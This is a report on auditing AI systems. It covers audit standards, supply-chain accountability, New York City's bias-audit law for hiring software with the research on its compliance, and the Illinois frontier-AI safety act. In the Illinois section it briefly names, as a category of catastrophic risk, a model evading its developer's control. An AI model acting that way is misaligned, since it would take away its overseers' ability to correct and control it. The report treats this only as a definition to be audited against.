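# Auditing AI Development Across the Supply Chain: Audit Standards, Reporting Duties and Human Oversight

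## What an AI audit is and who supplies an AI system

An AI audit examines an artificial-intelligence system, or an organisation that builds or uses one, against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Auditing is routine in finance, healthcare and food safety. It is newer in AI, where regulators, consultancies, journalists, academics and campaign groups all do work called auditing. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil-liberties group, describes state laws, federal bills and industry proposals under which outsiders would assess AI systems.

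Most AI systems have several makers. One company may collect the data and another label it, a large laboratory may train the model, and a smaller firm may turn that model into a product. The organisation that uses the product may not know about many of them. An auditor therefore has to decide which organisations to examine, as well as what to examine.

### The parts of an audit

The general vocabulary of auditing comes from ISO, the international standards body. Its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering objective evidence and judging how far it satisfies the audit criteria.

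An audit of software that ranks job applicants might examine either the software itself or the vendor's procedures for testing it. The auditor compares the evidence with a set of requirements, called criteria, which may come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or the company's own policy. One criterion from US employment practice is the four-fifths rule, which treats a selection rate below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate as a warning sign of discrimination. If the software passes 30 of every 100 men and 21 of every 100 women, the ratio is 0.7 and the software does not meet the rule. The evidence here would be records of who applied and who passed. ISO expects auditors to work from samples because their time is limited, so the choice of sample limits how much confidence the conclusion deserves.

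ISO's definition of an audit goes no further than reaching a conclusion. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, adds a purpose. It counts an assessment as an audit only if the assessment has a specific target, compares that target with stated expectations, and aims at accountability, meaning that somebody may have to answer for the result. The consequence might be a fine, a redesign or the withdrawal of a product. Under this definition, a fairness test on a toy model that researchers trained themselves is not an audit.

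Several related activities use the same techniques as audits, and Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, complains that people use their names interchangeably. A model evaluation measures what a system does, as when the US standards agency NIST tests the accuracy of facial-recognition software. The measurement can serve as evidence in an audit once someone has defined an acceptable result. An impact assessment examines who might be harmed and how, as the consultancy BSR did when it studied Facebook's effect on human rights in Myanmar. Birhane and colleagues classify that study as a corporate audit, so the distinction is not firm. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising a British report on these terms, distinguishes assessments of possible harm before launch from evaluations of actual effects afterwards.

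Certification is a decision based on an audit. For example, a certification body audits a software company's quality management against a published standard, then issues a certificate that customers can rely on. Certification needs more groundwork than the other activities. The UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (2021) listed separate standards for how a system must perform, how it is certified, what an audit must measure and report, and how the people who do the work are accredited. It named the lack of commonly accepted standards as the main barrier.

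A regulator's inspection differs because the regulator has legal powers. The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data-protection law, reads documents, runs tests and interviews key staff, and can fine organisations that break the law. It fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data.

### Who does the auditing

ISO classifies audits by the auditor's relation to the auditee, the organisation under audit. An organisation conducts a first-party, or internal, audit on itself or has someone do so on its behalf. External audits are either second-party, where a customer or another interested party audits a supplier, or third-party, where a certification body or government agency conducts the audit. Birhane and colleagues instead count an auditor as internal if it has a contract with the auditee and external if it does not. A certification body that a company selects and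 pays is therefore external under ISO's definition but internal under theirs. A reader who sees "external audit" in a press release needs to know which definition it uses.

The consultancy ORCAA's audit of HireVue shows why the contract matters. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned ORCAA to audit its tools for campus and early-career hiring and defined the scope itself. HireVue later announced changes, including an end to facial analysis, but only after the Electronic Privacy Information Center had filed a complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission. Critics said that HireVue had misrepresented ORCAA's findings. Bogen therefore treats independence as a matter of degree, which depends on who controls the audited systems, who chooses the questions, and how much of the findings the public sees.

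The more independent auditors are of a company, the less access they generally have to its systems. Internal auditors can examine a system before launch and ask colleagues for records, but *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) notes that companies rarely share the results with outsiders, and that outsiders give them little credence. Auditors without a contract can publish what they like, but they often have to test a product from the outside, after it has affected people.

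### How sure the conclusion is

AI auditing could make more use of financial auditors' distinction between reasonable and limited assurance. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard for assurance work beyond historical financial accounts, sets out both levels. Both are defined in terms of engagement risk, the risk that the auditor reaches an inappropriate conclusion about information that is materially wrong.

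For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces that risk to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, such as "the vendor's selection-rate figures are fairly stated". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and concludes only that nothing has come to the auditor's attention that suggests the figures are materially wrong. The work must still raise a reader's confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential". If the auditor cannot reach even that level, and qualifying the conclusion would not be enough, the standard calls for the auditor to disclaim any conclusion or withdraw.

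The IAASB's standard makes a second distinction that applies readily to AI. In an attestation engagement, the auditor checks a measurement made by someone else, usually the company, while in a direct engagement the auditor makes the measurement. For example, an auditor could check a vendor's bias statistics or run its own bias test, and a reader can't tell from the label "audited" alone which one took place. Professions also use the same terms differently. The Information Commissioner's Office uses "reasonable" and "limited" as two of its four grades for an organisation's compliance, whereas accountants use the words for the depth of their own work.

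### Which audits have consequences

Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and compared them with audits by journalists, civil-society groups, government bodies, law firms and consultancies. Few of the academic studies led to any visible change. The word "accountability" appeared in 14 per cent of abstracts for product, model or algorithm audits and in 9 per cent of abstracts for dataset audits.

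Journalism had the strongest record. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup contributed to a settlement that required Facebook to stop using an advertising tool for housing ads, and helped end the use of a liver-transplant algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients. The American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against algorithmic welfare cuts in Idaho. Birhane and colleagues conclude that naming a specific target, making specific demands and communicating the result mattered more than whether the auditor was internal or external, or whether the audit came before or after launch.

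That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison is biased in favor of the journalists. The review compares a broad sample of academic papers, most of them obscure, with work from two news outlets chosen for their prominence. A sample of every newspaper story about an algorithm would surely include many that changed nothing. The advice about specificity is better supported because it also fits the weak cases. For example, critics faulted the HireVue audit for being too general to support any particular demand.

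### One recruitment tool and its suppliers

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) call one organisation upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. They searched public documents for such links, starting from 36 large model companies, and found about 9,700 organisations in more than 13,000 documents. Many organisations are upstream in one relationship and downstream in another, so the links look more like a web than a chain.

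A retailer might use software to rank applicants for shop-manager jobs. A small firm sells the software, which runs on a language model from a large AI developer.

**Data collection.** The software firm starts with old job applications from earlier clients and a record of who was hired. The firm and those clients hold the evidence of where the data came from and what the applicants had agreed to. Under EU data-protection law, the main duties fall on the controller, the party that in fact controls the processing of personal data. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) recounts that the EU's Court of Justice has accepted that several parties along a chain can be controllers, including one that never has access to the data.

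**Labelling.** The old hiring decisions are a poor guide to merit, so the software firm pays a data-work company, an outsourcing business that supplies human labellers, to mark each application as strong or weak. That company mostly keeps the labelling instructions, the cases where labellers disagreed and the pay records. If anyone has an employer's duties to the labellers, it is mostly that company too, but on marketplace-style platforms the contract treats each worker as an independent business. *Where does AI come from?* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025), a study of data work in France, Madagascar and Venezuela, describes how technology companies set strict standards for this work while avoiding responsibility for supervising the workers or setting their wages. Data work also continues after release, when people check a system's outputs or quietly stand in for an algorithm that fails,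 so an auditor who looked for human labour only at the start would miss some of it.

**Model training.** The large developer trained the underlying language model before the software firm became a customer. The developer holds the model, the training records and the internal test results, while the software firm only sends text to the model over the internet and gets text back. Under the usual legal reading, the customer is the controller and the developer is a processor, a subordinate party that acts on instructions and has few obligations. Cobbe and colleagues object that this reverses the actual balance of power, since a small firm that can't negotiate its contract is in no position to instruct a large AI company. Courts can look past the contract to the facts, but only if someone brings a case.

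**Product building.** The software firm adapts the model with the labelled applications, writes its standing instructions (the "system prompt"), and sets the minimum score an applicant needs to advance. It holds the evidence on all of this but cannot see everything that shapes the output. *Position is Power* (2025), a paper on system prompts, points out that each organisation in such a chain can see only the prompts it added itself. The EU's AI Act classes hiring tools as high-risk. The software firm is the provider because it puts the tool on the market under its name. It therefore has duties of risk management, data governance, documentation and logging, and must complete a conformity assessment, the EU procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements.

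**Use by the employer.** If it kept records, the retailer knows who applied, who got an interview, who got the job, and how often its recruiters overruled the ranking. An auditor can check only what was recorded, and *Accountability Capture* (2025), which surveyed organisations that use algorithms for hiring and other purposes, treats what to record as the organisation's own decision. The retailer answers for its hiring decisions under discrimination law, is usually a controller of the applicants' data, and, as the deployer of a high-risk system, also has duties of human oversight under the AI Act.

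### Why nobody sees the whole chain

Suppose the tool ranks women lower than equally qualified men. The cause might be the old hiring records, the labelling instructions, the language model, the software firm's cut-off score, or two of these together. Each company can truthfully report that its own part met its specification.

Philosophers and computer scientists have long used the term "problem of many hands" for cases where so many people contribute to an outcome that it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, when she was writing about teams inside an organisation and borrowed components. Cobbe and colleagues argue that AI has made the problem worse, because the contributors are now separate companies that keep control of their own components and sell access to them as a service. They call the limit of what each company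 can see its "accountability horizon". A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those partners deal with, but it may know nothing about the rest of the chain.

Cobbe and colleagues also argue that assessing a risk requires knowing both how the system was made and where people will use it. Model developers lack detailed knowledge of their customers' many uses, and customers cannot see how the model was trained. In many cases, no party knows enough to assess the risk reliably, so they infer that risk management is "arguably not appropriate" as a way of governing such systems. Testing each component separately does not solve this problem, since the tests may rest on different assumptions, and a guarantee that holds for one component may fail when the components run together.

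The inference is probably too strong. The paper is a conceptual argument and does not measure how often companies lack the information they need, or how much they could get by asking. It also acknowledges that some actors matter far more to the outcome than others, so an auditor could start with those. It follows only that an audit confined to one company supports a conclusion about that company's part, and that a clean result for the software firm is little evidence about the labelling or the underlying model.

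More public information would be of limited help. The map by Cen and colleagues is densest around the big model companies where their search began, and it omits private deals, which would normally include a contract between a software firm and a labelling company. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) attributes much of the lack of information-sharing between suppliers to commercial confidentiality. It proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Applying that test would require evidence from several companies.

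### Auditing, reporting and overseeing

Reporting, auditing and overseeing the recruitment tool are separate activities, though people often treat them as one. The software firm reports when it publishes the tool's selection rates for men and women each year. Readers learn what the firm chose or had to disclose, and they have only the firm's word that it is accurate. An independent examiner audits those figures by comparing them with the underlying records and stating a conclusion. A recruiter at the retailer oversees the tool in use when they notice a good candidate near the bottom of its list and invite her to interview anyway.

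Bogen's four goals for assessment (to inform, to evaluate, to communicate and to change behaviour) help to distinguish reporting, audits and oversight. Reporting mainly communicates, while an audit evaluates and then needs its own report before anyone can act on it. Oversight acts directly on the case at hand. Verma and colleagues note that the EU expert group whose guidelines preceded the AI Act put human oversight and accountability under separate headings, with auditability under accountability.

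The activities can still support one another. An auditor can check a published report and examine whether recruiters have the time, training and authority to overrule the ranking. But an auditor who visits once a year cannot intervene when the software rejects a candidate, and a conscientious recruiter who sees one list at a time may never notice that the tool marks women down across all of them.

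## New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor compare its results across racial groups and between men and women every year, publish a summary of the audit, and tell applicants about the tool beforehand. Academics and state auditors have since studied the law, so there is better evidence from New York than from most places about how compulsory AI audits work in practice.

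### Which tools and which duties

The law applies to any "automated employment decision tool", meaning software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, rank or classify people, and that substantially assists or replaces human discretion in hiring or promotion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrows "substantially" to three situations: the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a recruiter's.

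If an employer gives the software's score 40 per cent of the weight in its decision and two interviews 30 per cent each, it needs an audit. A second employer that buys the same software but gives the score 30 per cent and the interviews 35 per cent each does not need one.

The audit requirement covers tools that screen CVs at an early stage, even if they do not make the final decision. It does not cover searching a CV database for people to invite, because those people have not applied for a specific job. The job must also have some tie to an office in the city.

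The auditor calculates how often the tool selects members of each group by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The calculation need not cover age, disability or religion. The employer posts the results on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, and the number whose sex or race was unknown. The employer must give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice of the tool. The notice must include instructions for requesting a different selection process, but the employer need not offer one.

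The auditor must not have helped build, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. No licence or register exists for these auditors. Because the audited side hires the auditor, Birhane and colleagues would class these as internal audits, regardless of the legal term.

Breaking the law carries a civil penalty of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The department handles missing audits and notices, and sends complaints about discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

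### A calculation without a pass mark

The central figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. If a tool advances 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 for women and 1 for men. For software that scores applicants without selecting anyone, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants instead of the selection rate.

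Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers for employers, confirms that the law requires no specific action after a bad result. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule, or even 0.2, and keep using the tool without breaching Local Law 144. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and a low published ratio could help someone bring a case under them.

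New York City's rules describe in some detail what a bias audit must measure but set no standard for judging the result, so a hiring tool that has "passed" an audit has only had its ratios calculated. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules also let the auditor decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

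### Small groups and pooled data

The ratio of 0.75 in the example is based on 200 people. If the tool treated men and women alike, chance would still produce a gap at least that wide about one time in seven. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women and the same selection rates, chance would almost never produce such a gap. The ratio is 0.75 in both cases, and the city does not ask the auditor for a margin of error.

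The worked examples in the department's own rule have this problem. In one, a tool screens 2,571 applicants, and only Native American women have a ratio below 0.8. The tool advances 7 of 17, for a ratio of 0.789. Advancing one more would raise the ratio to 0.90. In the other example, three of four Pacific Islander men and two of four Pacific Islander women score above the median, so a difference of one person produces ratios of 1.00 and 0.67.

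Auditors may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. This rule is odd because it depends on a group's share of the data rather than its size. In the second example, four people are 2.4 per cent of the 168 applicants, so the auditor has to calculate a ratio for them. In a pool of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could omit a group of 1,900, which is large enough for a reliable estimate. The 17 Native American women are under 1 per cent of their pool, so an auditor could have left out the only low ratio in that table. The summary would still have to give their number and selection rate, and a reader could use these to work out the ratio.

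Employers that use the same tool may also rely on one audit of their combined data if each has contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. There is no minimum contribution, and the employers do not have to be hiring for similar jobs. The figures below are invented to illustrate a possible result.

| | Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.50 |
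| Employer B | 450 of 900 | 450 of 900 | 1.00 |
| A and B pooled | 490 of 1,000 | 470 of 1,000 | 0.96 |

Both employers can post the combined ratio of 0.96, and a woman applying to employer A has no way to learn that it advances men at twice the rate. Pooling can also create a gap that exists at neither employer. If women mostly apply to the more selective of two firms, the combined ratio will be low even when each firm selects men and women at equal rates. A larger sample makes the figure more stable, but the figure is an average across the tool's customers and may not match the ratio at any of them.

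### What employers published

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students at Cornell University look for the audits as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice.

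The sample probably overstates compliance with the law. Its source list included employers whose audits the researchers had already found in a pilot search, as well as large internship providers and firms that recruit Cornell graduates. On the other hand, the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent by email.

Finding reports from 18 of 391 employers does not establish a compliance rate of 5 per cent, because some of those employers used no such software and others used it in a way that the law does not cover. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases in which an observer finds no report and cannot establish whether the employer owed one. When Consumer Reports wrote to the employers on the researchers' behalf, 26 replied, and 23 of them said that the law did not apply to them. They may well have been right, but nobody outside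 the companies could check.

The published audits were mostly favorable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios in 13 distinct reports below 0.8. Employers with bad figures had a reason to keep them private, since a published ratio can be used as evidence in a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues calculate the maximum penalty for non-compliance at $547,500 a year and argue that federal or private cases can cost much more. The one federal settlement they cite, over software that screened out older applicants, was for $365,000, less than that maximum. But an employer's lawyer would compare the cost of a lawsuit with the city's likely fine, which was close to zero, rather than with the maximum.

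A later study, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), covered more reports. The researchers spent hundreds of hours collecting every published audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one position as one audit. Of these audits, 53 per cent had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the nine out of 386, because a report contains about 30 ratios on average and a single low one is enough to count. All the low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex, and none came from comparing men with women overall.

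Many of these audits provide little information about the tool in use. About 16 per cent of the reports relied on test data, which the rules allow when there are too few real applicants. At least one auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Several employers that used tools from the vendor HireVue, including JetBlue and Pfizer, appeared to have posted results from the same analysis. Pooling data across employers might explain this, but the reports did not make that clear.

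Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the required calculation leaves such people out. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. Suppose that *x* applicants are unknown and might all belong to one group. The group's true selection rate then lies between

selected / (applied + *x*) and (selected + *x*) / (applied + *x*).

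In the earlier example, 30 of 100 women advanced. If all 50 unknown applicants were women, the women's rate could be anything from 30/150 to 80/150, or 20 to 53 per cent. The men's rate was 40 per cent, so the impact ratio could be between 0.5 and 1.33. By the same method, 70 per cent of the ratios in the published audits that disclosed the number of unknowns could have been below 0.8.

That is a worst case, and it can't hold for every group at once, because the same unknown applicants can't belong to all of them. If the unknown applicants have the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the share falls to 28 per cent. Even at 28 per cent, a published 0.85 is hard to interpret when the report has many unknown applicants.

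### What auditors reported

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Most auditors liked the law's aim but thought the law was a weak mechanism, and they complained about its scope. One said the first hurdle for many auditors was clients asking whether an audit was a good use of resources.

Auditors often had trouble getting the data. The employer is responsible for the audit, but the vendor often holds the records and has no duty to hand them over. One auditor called the vendor the only adversarial party in the process and described having to be aggressive to get anything. Other auditors ran into non-disclosure agreements between vendor and employer. The rules also give little guidance on which records to use, and the same auditor remarked that a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows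 that would give stellar results".

Some practices were plainly improper. The city forbids auditors from inferring applicants' race or sex, but interviewees said people still inferred them from names. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because about half the national population is male. Interviewees also said some employers had used another of their own departments as the "independent" auditor.

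They also disagreed about what an auditor is. Some thought they could advise a client on how to fix its software and still audit it. Others thought giving such advice destroyed their independence, and two refused to be called auditors for that reason. Advice paid better than the audit, which may happen only once a year. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 addresses this conflict in US financial auditing by barring auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

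Auditors gain business from wider and stricter rules, so they have a financial interest in complaining that the law is narrow. Their admissions about invented and inferred data are more convincing because they make the profession look bad. Seventeen interviews cannot show how common these practices were.

### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit found enforcement "ineffective", with poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of compliance. According to RiskTemplate's compliance guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance,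 where the city had found one.

"Potential" is the right word, for the reason Wright and colleagues give. According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. A regulator that relies mainly on complaints gets little evidence in such cases, because applicants who don't know about the software won't complain about it. Still, 17 against one is a large gap for two public bodies applying the same law, and the law's scope can't explain all of it, because the state's reviewers had to work with the same definitions.

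The Comptroller made 13 recommendations. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection committed to adopting most of them, and tells employers to expect stricter enforcement. DCI performs these bias audits and would benefit if employers expected stricter enforcement. The New York City Council has also passed *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which orders a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools affect employees. The study may lead to new rules, but it places no new duty on employers. The department's web page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still lists the original conditions for using a tool: an audit within the past year, public results and notice to applicants.

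### The employer, the platform and the vendor

Better enforcement would produce more audits but would not settle who can act on them. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) reviews research on AI hiring and compares Local Law 144 with Colorado's AI law and the EU AI Act. The EU AI Act divides duties between the provider of a recruitment system and the employer that deploys it. New York places them all on the employer, partly because the city has little power over software companies based elsewhere.

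A retailer that uses software to rank applicants for shop-manager jobs, for example, must have it audited. Applicants may have applied through a job platform such as LinkedIn or Indeed, which holds data the auditor needs but doesn't have to share it. The vendor controls the ranking model and can decline to take part in the audit by citing trade secrets. If the audit still goes ahead and finds an impact ratio of 0.75 for women, the retailer is legally responsible for the result but can't fix it. The vendor has the technical means to fix it, but the city's law doesn't require it to.

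Sharma and Molamohammadi divide the difficulty into four "convolutions". Evaluation and attribution convolution are again the problem of many hands, because separate tests miss a bias that arises when components interact, and no party can trace its cause. Remediation convolution arises because the company that must correct the disparity differs from the company that can correct it, and nothing obliges them to coordinate. The result is accountability convolution, in which no party has both the visibility and the control needed to make the whole system fair.

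In one fictional case, a vendor acquires the specialist firm that built its matching model, and the version in use now differs from the one in the fairness documentation. A recruiter notices that the system is filtering out certain groups. Although each company has met its own obligations, nobody can establish whether the cause is the new version, the employer's thresholds or their interaction.

The study's remedy is to give each party duties that fit what it controls.

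| Party | Duties that Sharma and Molamohammadi propose |
|---|---|
| Vendor | Disclose which definition of fairness the tool aims at and which other approaches it conflicts with; keep a history of versions and updates; say whether applicants' data will retrain models for other clients |
| Employer | Log thresholds and manual overrides; train recruiters on when to overrule the tool; decide in advance what level of disparity will suspend it; reconsider past applicants after discovering bias |
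| Auditor | Map the components and who controls each; test them separately and together; repeat the audit at least quarterly and after major changes |
| Employer and vendor, by contract | Agree who corrects bias in the training data and who corrects it in the settings, by when and at whose cost |

The contract terms matter most because they are the only item in the table that links the duty to correct a bias with the ability to correct it. The study recommends no separate duties for job platforms, though it identifies them as holding data that the audit needs. This is a serious omission unless platforms count as vendors. Sharma and Molamohammadi acknowledge that nobody has tested these proposals.

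*Disclosure or Marketing* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of how the disclosure duties might turn out. It examines a standard form on which vendors describe their AI products to US state and local governments, drawing on 39 completed forms and interviews with 19 people who write or use them. Vendors often treated the form as marketing, and many answers lacked the detail on design and testing that a buyer would need. A contract could demand more than these voluntary disclosures provided, but a small retailer buying standard software has less bargaining power than a city government.

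Sharma and Molamohammadi go further, arguing that no single party could audit the integrated system even if everyone cooperated fully. That seems wrong, at least for measuring outcomes. An auditor can calculate the impact ratio from counts of who applied and who advanced, without looking inside any component. Finding the cause of a gap between groups is harder, but with full cooperation an auditor could rerun the same applications with a different threshold or an older version of the model and see which change closes the gap. The main obstacle is that vendors and platforms may refuse to cooperate, which a law or a contract could change.

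The employer can also stop using the tool without anyone's permission, though switching is costly and the replacement may be no better. So although nobody can fix the software, the employer has some ability to fix its hiring process.

### Whether a narrow audit is at least enforceable

A defender of Local Law 144 could accept most of these criticisms and still prefer it to something more ambitious. The impact ratio is easy to calculate, and an official can check it in a minute. A duty to show that software is "fair" would first require agreement on what fairness means, and several common definitions conflict. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by practitioners who conduct such audits, shows that auditors can turn the New York requirements into fixed criteria, but it also warns that a purely mathematical test is not enough to prevent discriminatory outcomes.

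The common measure has had benefits. Without it, Gerchick and colleagues could not have compared 116 audits from 11 auditing firms. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had chosen not to use these tools for jobs in New York. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the audits ensured companies had a single document on their AI system.

The claim that the audit is enforceable has much weaker support. Audits differed even in their arithmetic. Of those that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 54 per cent contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the official formula because it divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. An official could have caught those errors from the published reports alone. As of their 2025 paper, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law.

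The deeper problem is that employers decide privately whether they need an audit. That depends on how much weight their recruiters give to a score, which an inspector can't determine from a website. The audit itself is a simple calculation, but that doesn't help much if an employer decides it doesn't need one.

Changing what triggers the audit would probably do more good than improving the metric. Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data, however the employer says it uses the result. Gerchick and colleagues propose requiring employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool. With both changes, an employer that used a scoring tool without a registered audit would be breaking the law, even if the audit's calculation stayed as narrow as it is now.

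The case for a pass mark is less clear. Wright and colleagues suggest that a future law could set a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one. Under the present scope rules, that would give employers with low ratios another reason to declare their tools exempt. With groups as small as 17 people, some tools would also fail by chance, so the law would need a minimum sample size or a statistical test. Illinois has instead amended its Human Rights Act to prohibit discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and require notice of its use since January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a US legal group.

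A minimum ratio would also need a remedy that the employer can carry out. New York cannot usefully order a retailer to retrain a vendor's model, but it could order the retailer to stop using the tool. If the vendor is outside the city's jurisdiction, the loss of customers may be the only pressure the city can apply.

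## Illinois: yearly audits and reporting duties for frontier developers

Illinois places its audit duty on the companies that train the largest models, much further up the supply chain than New York City, which makes employers responsible for auditing the software they use. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, often called SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The Act requires the biggest developers to publish a plan for limiting catastrophic risk, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. No other US state requires such audits of frontier developers.

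The Act calls the plan a frontier AI framework and defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover a language model that ranks women below equally qualified men, so an Illinois auditor would have no reason to check for this bias.

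### Which developers, and from when

A frontier developer is a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The audit duty applies only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Frontier developers with less revenue, such as a start-up funded by investors, must still report serious incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but they do not need a framework or an audit.

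The Act, including its incident reporting duties, takes effect on 1 January 2027, except for the framework and audit requirements, which start on 1 January 2028. A company that crosses the revenue threshold later has 90 days before its audit duty begins. Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, gives 1 January 2028 as the law's effective date, which is correct only for the framework and audit.

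The Act requires developers to retain an auditor each year but sets no deadline for finishing the audit. An auditor who started in January 2028 would also judge compliance with a framework that had been compulsory for only a few days. The first informative reports will probably appear in late 2028 or 2029.

### What the auditor examines

The audit covers compliance with Section 10 of the Act. Besides the provisions on the company's own framework, that section requires the company to publish a report on each new model and send the state its summaries of risk from internal use, and it bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The rules on incident reports, ownership disclosure and whistleblowers are in other sections. Cooley is therefore too broad in describing the audit as covering the whole law, while some other summaries are too narrow because they mention only the framework. A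 company could miss the deadline for reporting a serious incident and still receive a clean audit, although a careful auditor would probably notice the lapse because the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents.

The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the findings. The developer can still choose its auditor and replace one that was too critical. It may also be able to buy consulting from the same firm, since the Act does not define "financial interest". Birhane and colleagues would class both this audit and New York's as internal. Illinois has no register of approved auditors, an idea California lawmakers have taken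 up.

The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. The developer can insist that the auditor read sensitive files on the developer's premises, take limited notes and remove no copies. These limits are sensible for a file that explains how to defeat a model's safeguards, but an auditor with few notes will have trouble showing later what evidence supported the conclusion. The access clause refers only to "materials" and does not mention interviewing staff or testing the model, so a reluctant developer could argue that it has to provide only documents.

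In the audit report, the auditor must state whether the developer "substantially complied" with Section 10, describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people in charge of the framework have real authority. The lead auditor signs the report, which also names the audit staff, discloses their conflicts of interest, and describes their methods and the kind of information they reviewed.

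### "Substantially complied"

The Act does not define the phrase. In ordinary legal use, it means that a party met a requirement in every important respect, despite minor faults.

Suppose a developer's framework promises twelve tests for dangerous capabilities before each release. If the developer ran all twelve but filed one result two days late, any auditor would find substantial compliance. If it ran eleven but skipped the test for biological weapons, few people would call that substantial compliance. Competent auditors could disagree if the developer ran all twelve tests on a version of the model from three weeks before release and then kept training it. The duty to describe material deviations helps here, because a reader who knows the facts can reject the auditor's verdict.

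A company that receives a favourable audit verdict can still be sued. If a large developer fails to comply with its own framework, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The penalty clause does not contain the word "substantially". A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company subject to the audit duty.

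The Act also leaves open how sure the auditor has to be. It appears to permit either reasonable assurance or the weaker, limited kind.

### Generally accepted standards for a new kind of audit

The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the rules for auditing financial statements. They cover planning, evidence, documentation and independence, and much of this also applies to AI, as do ISO's general guidelines. But neither the accounting rules nor the ISO guidelines specify how hard a company should try to get a model to show a dangerous ability before concluding that the model lacks it.

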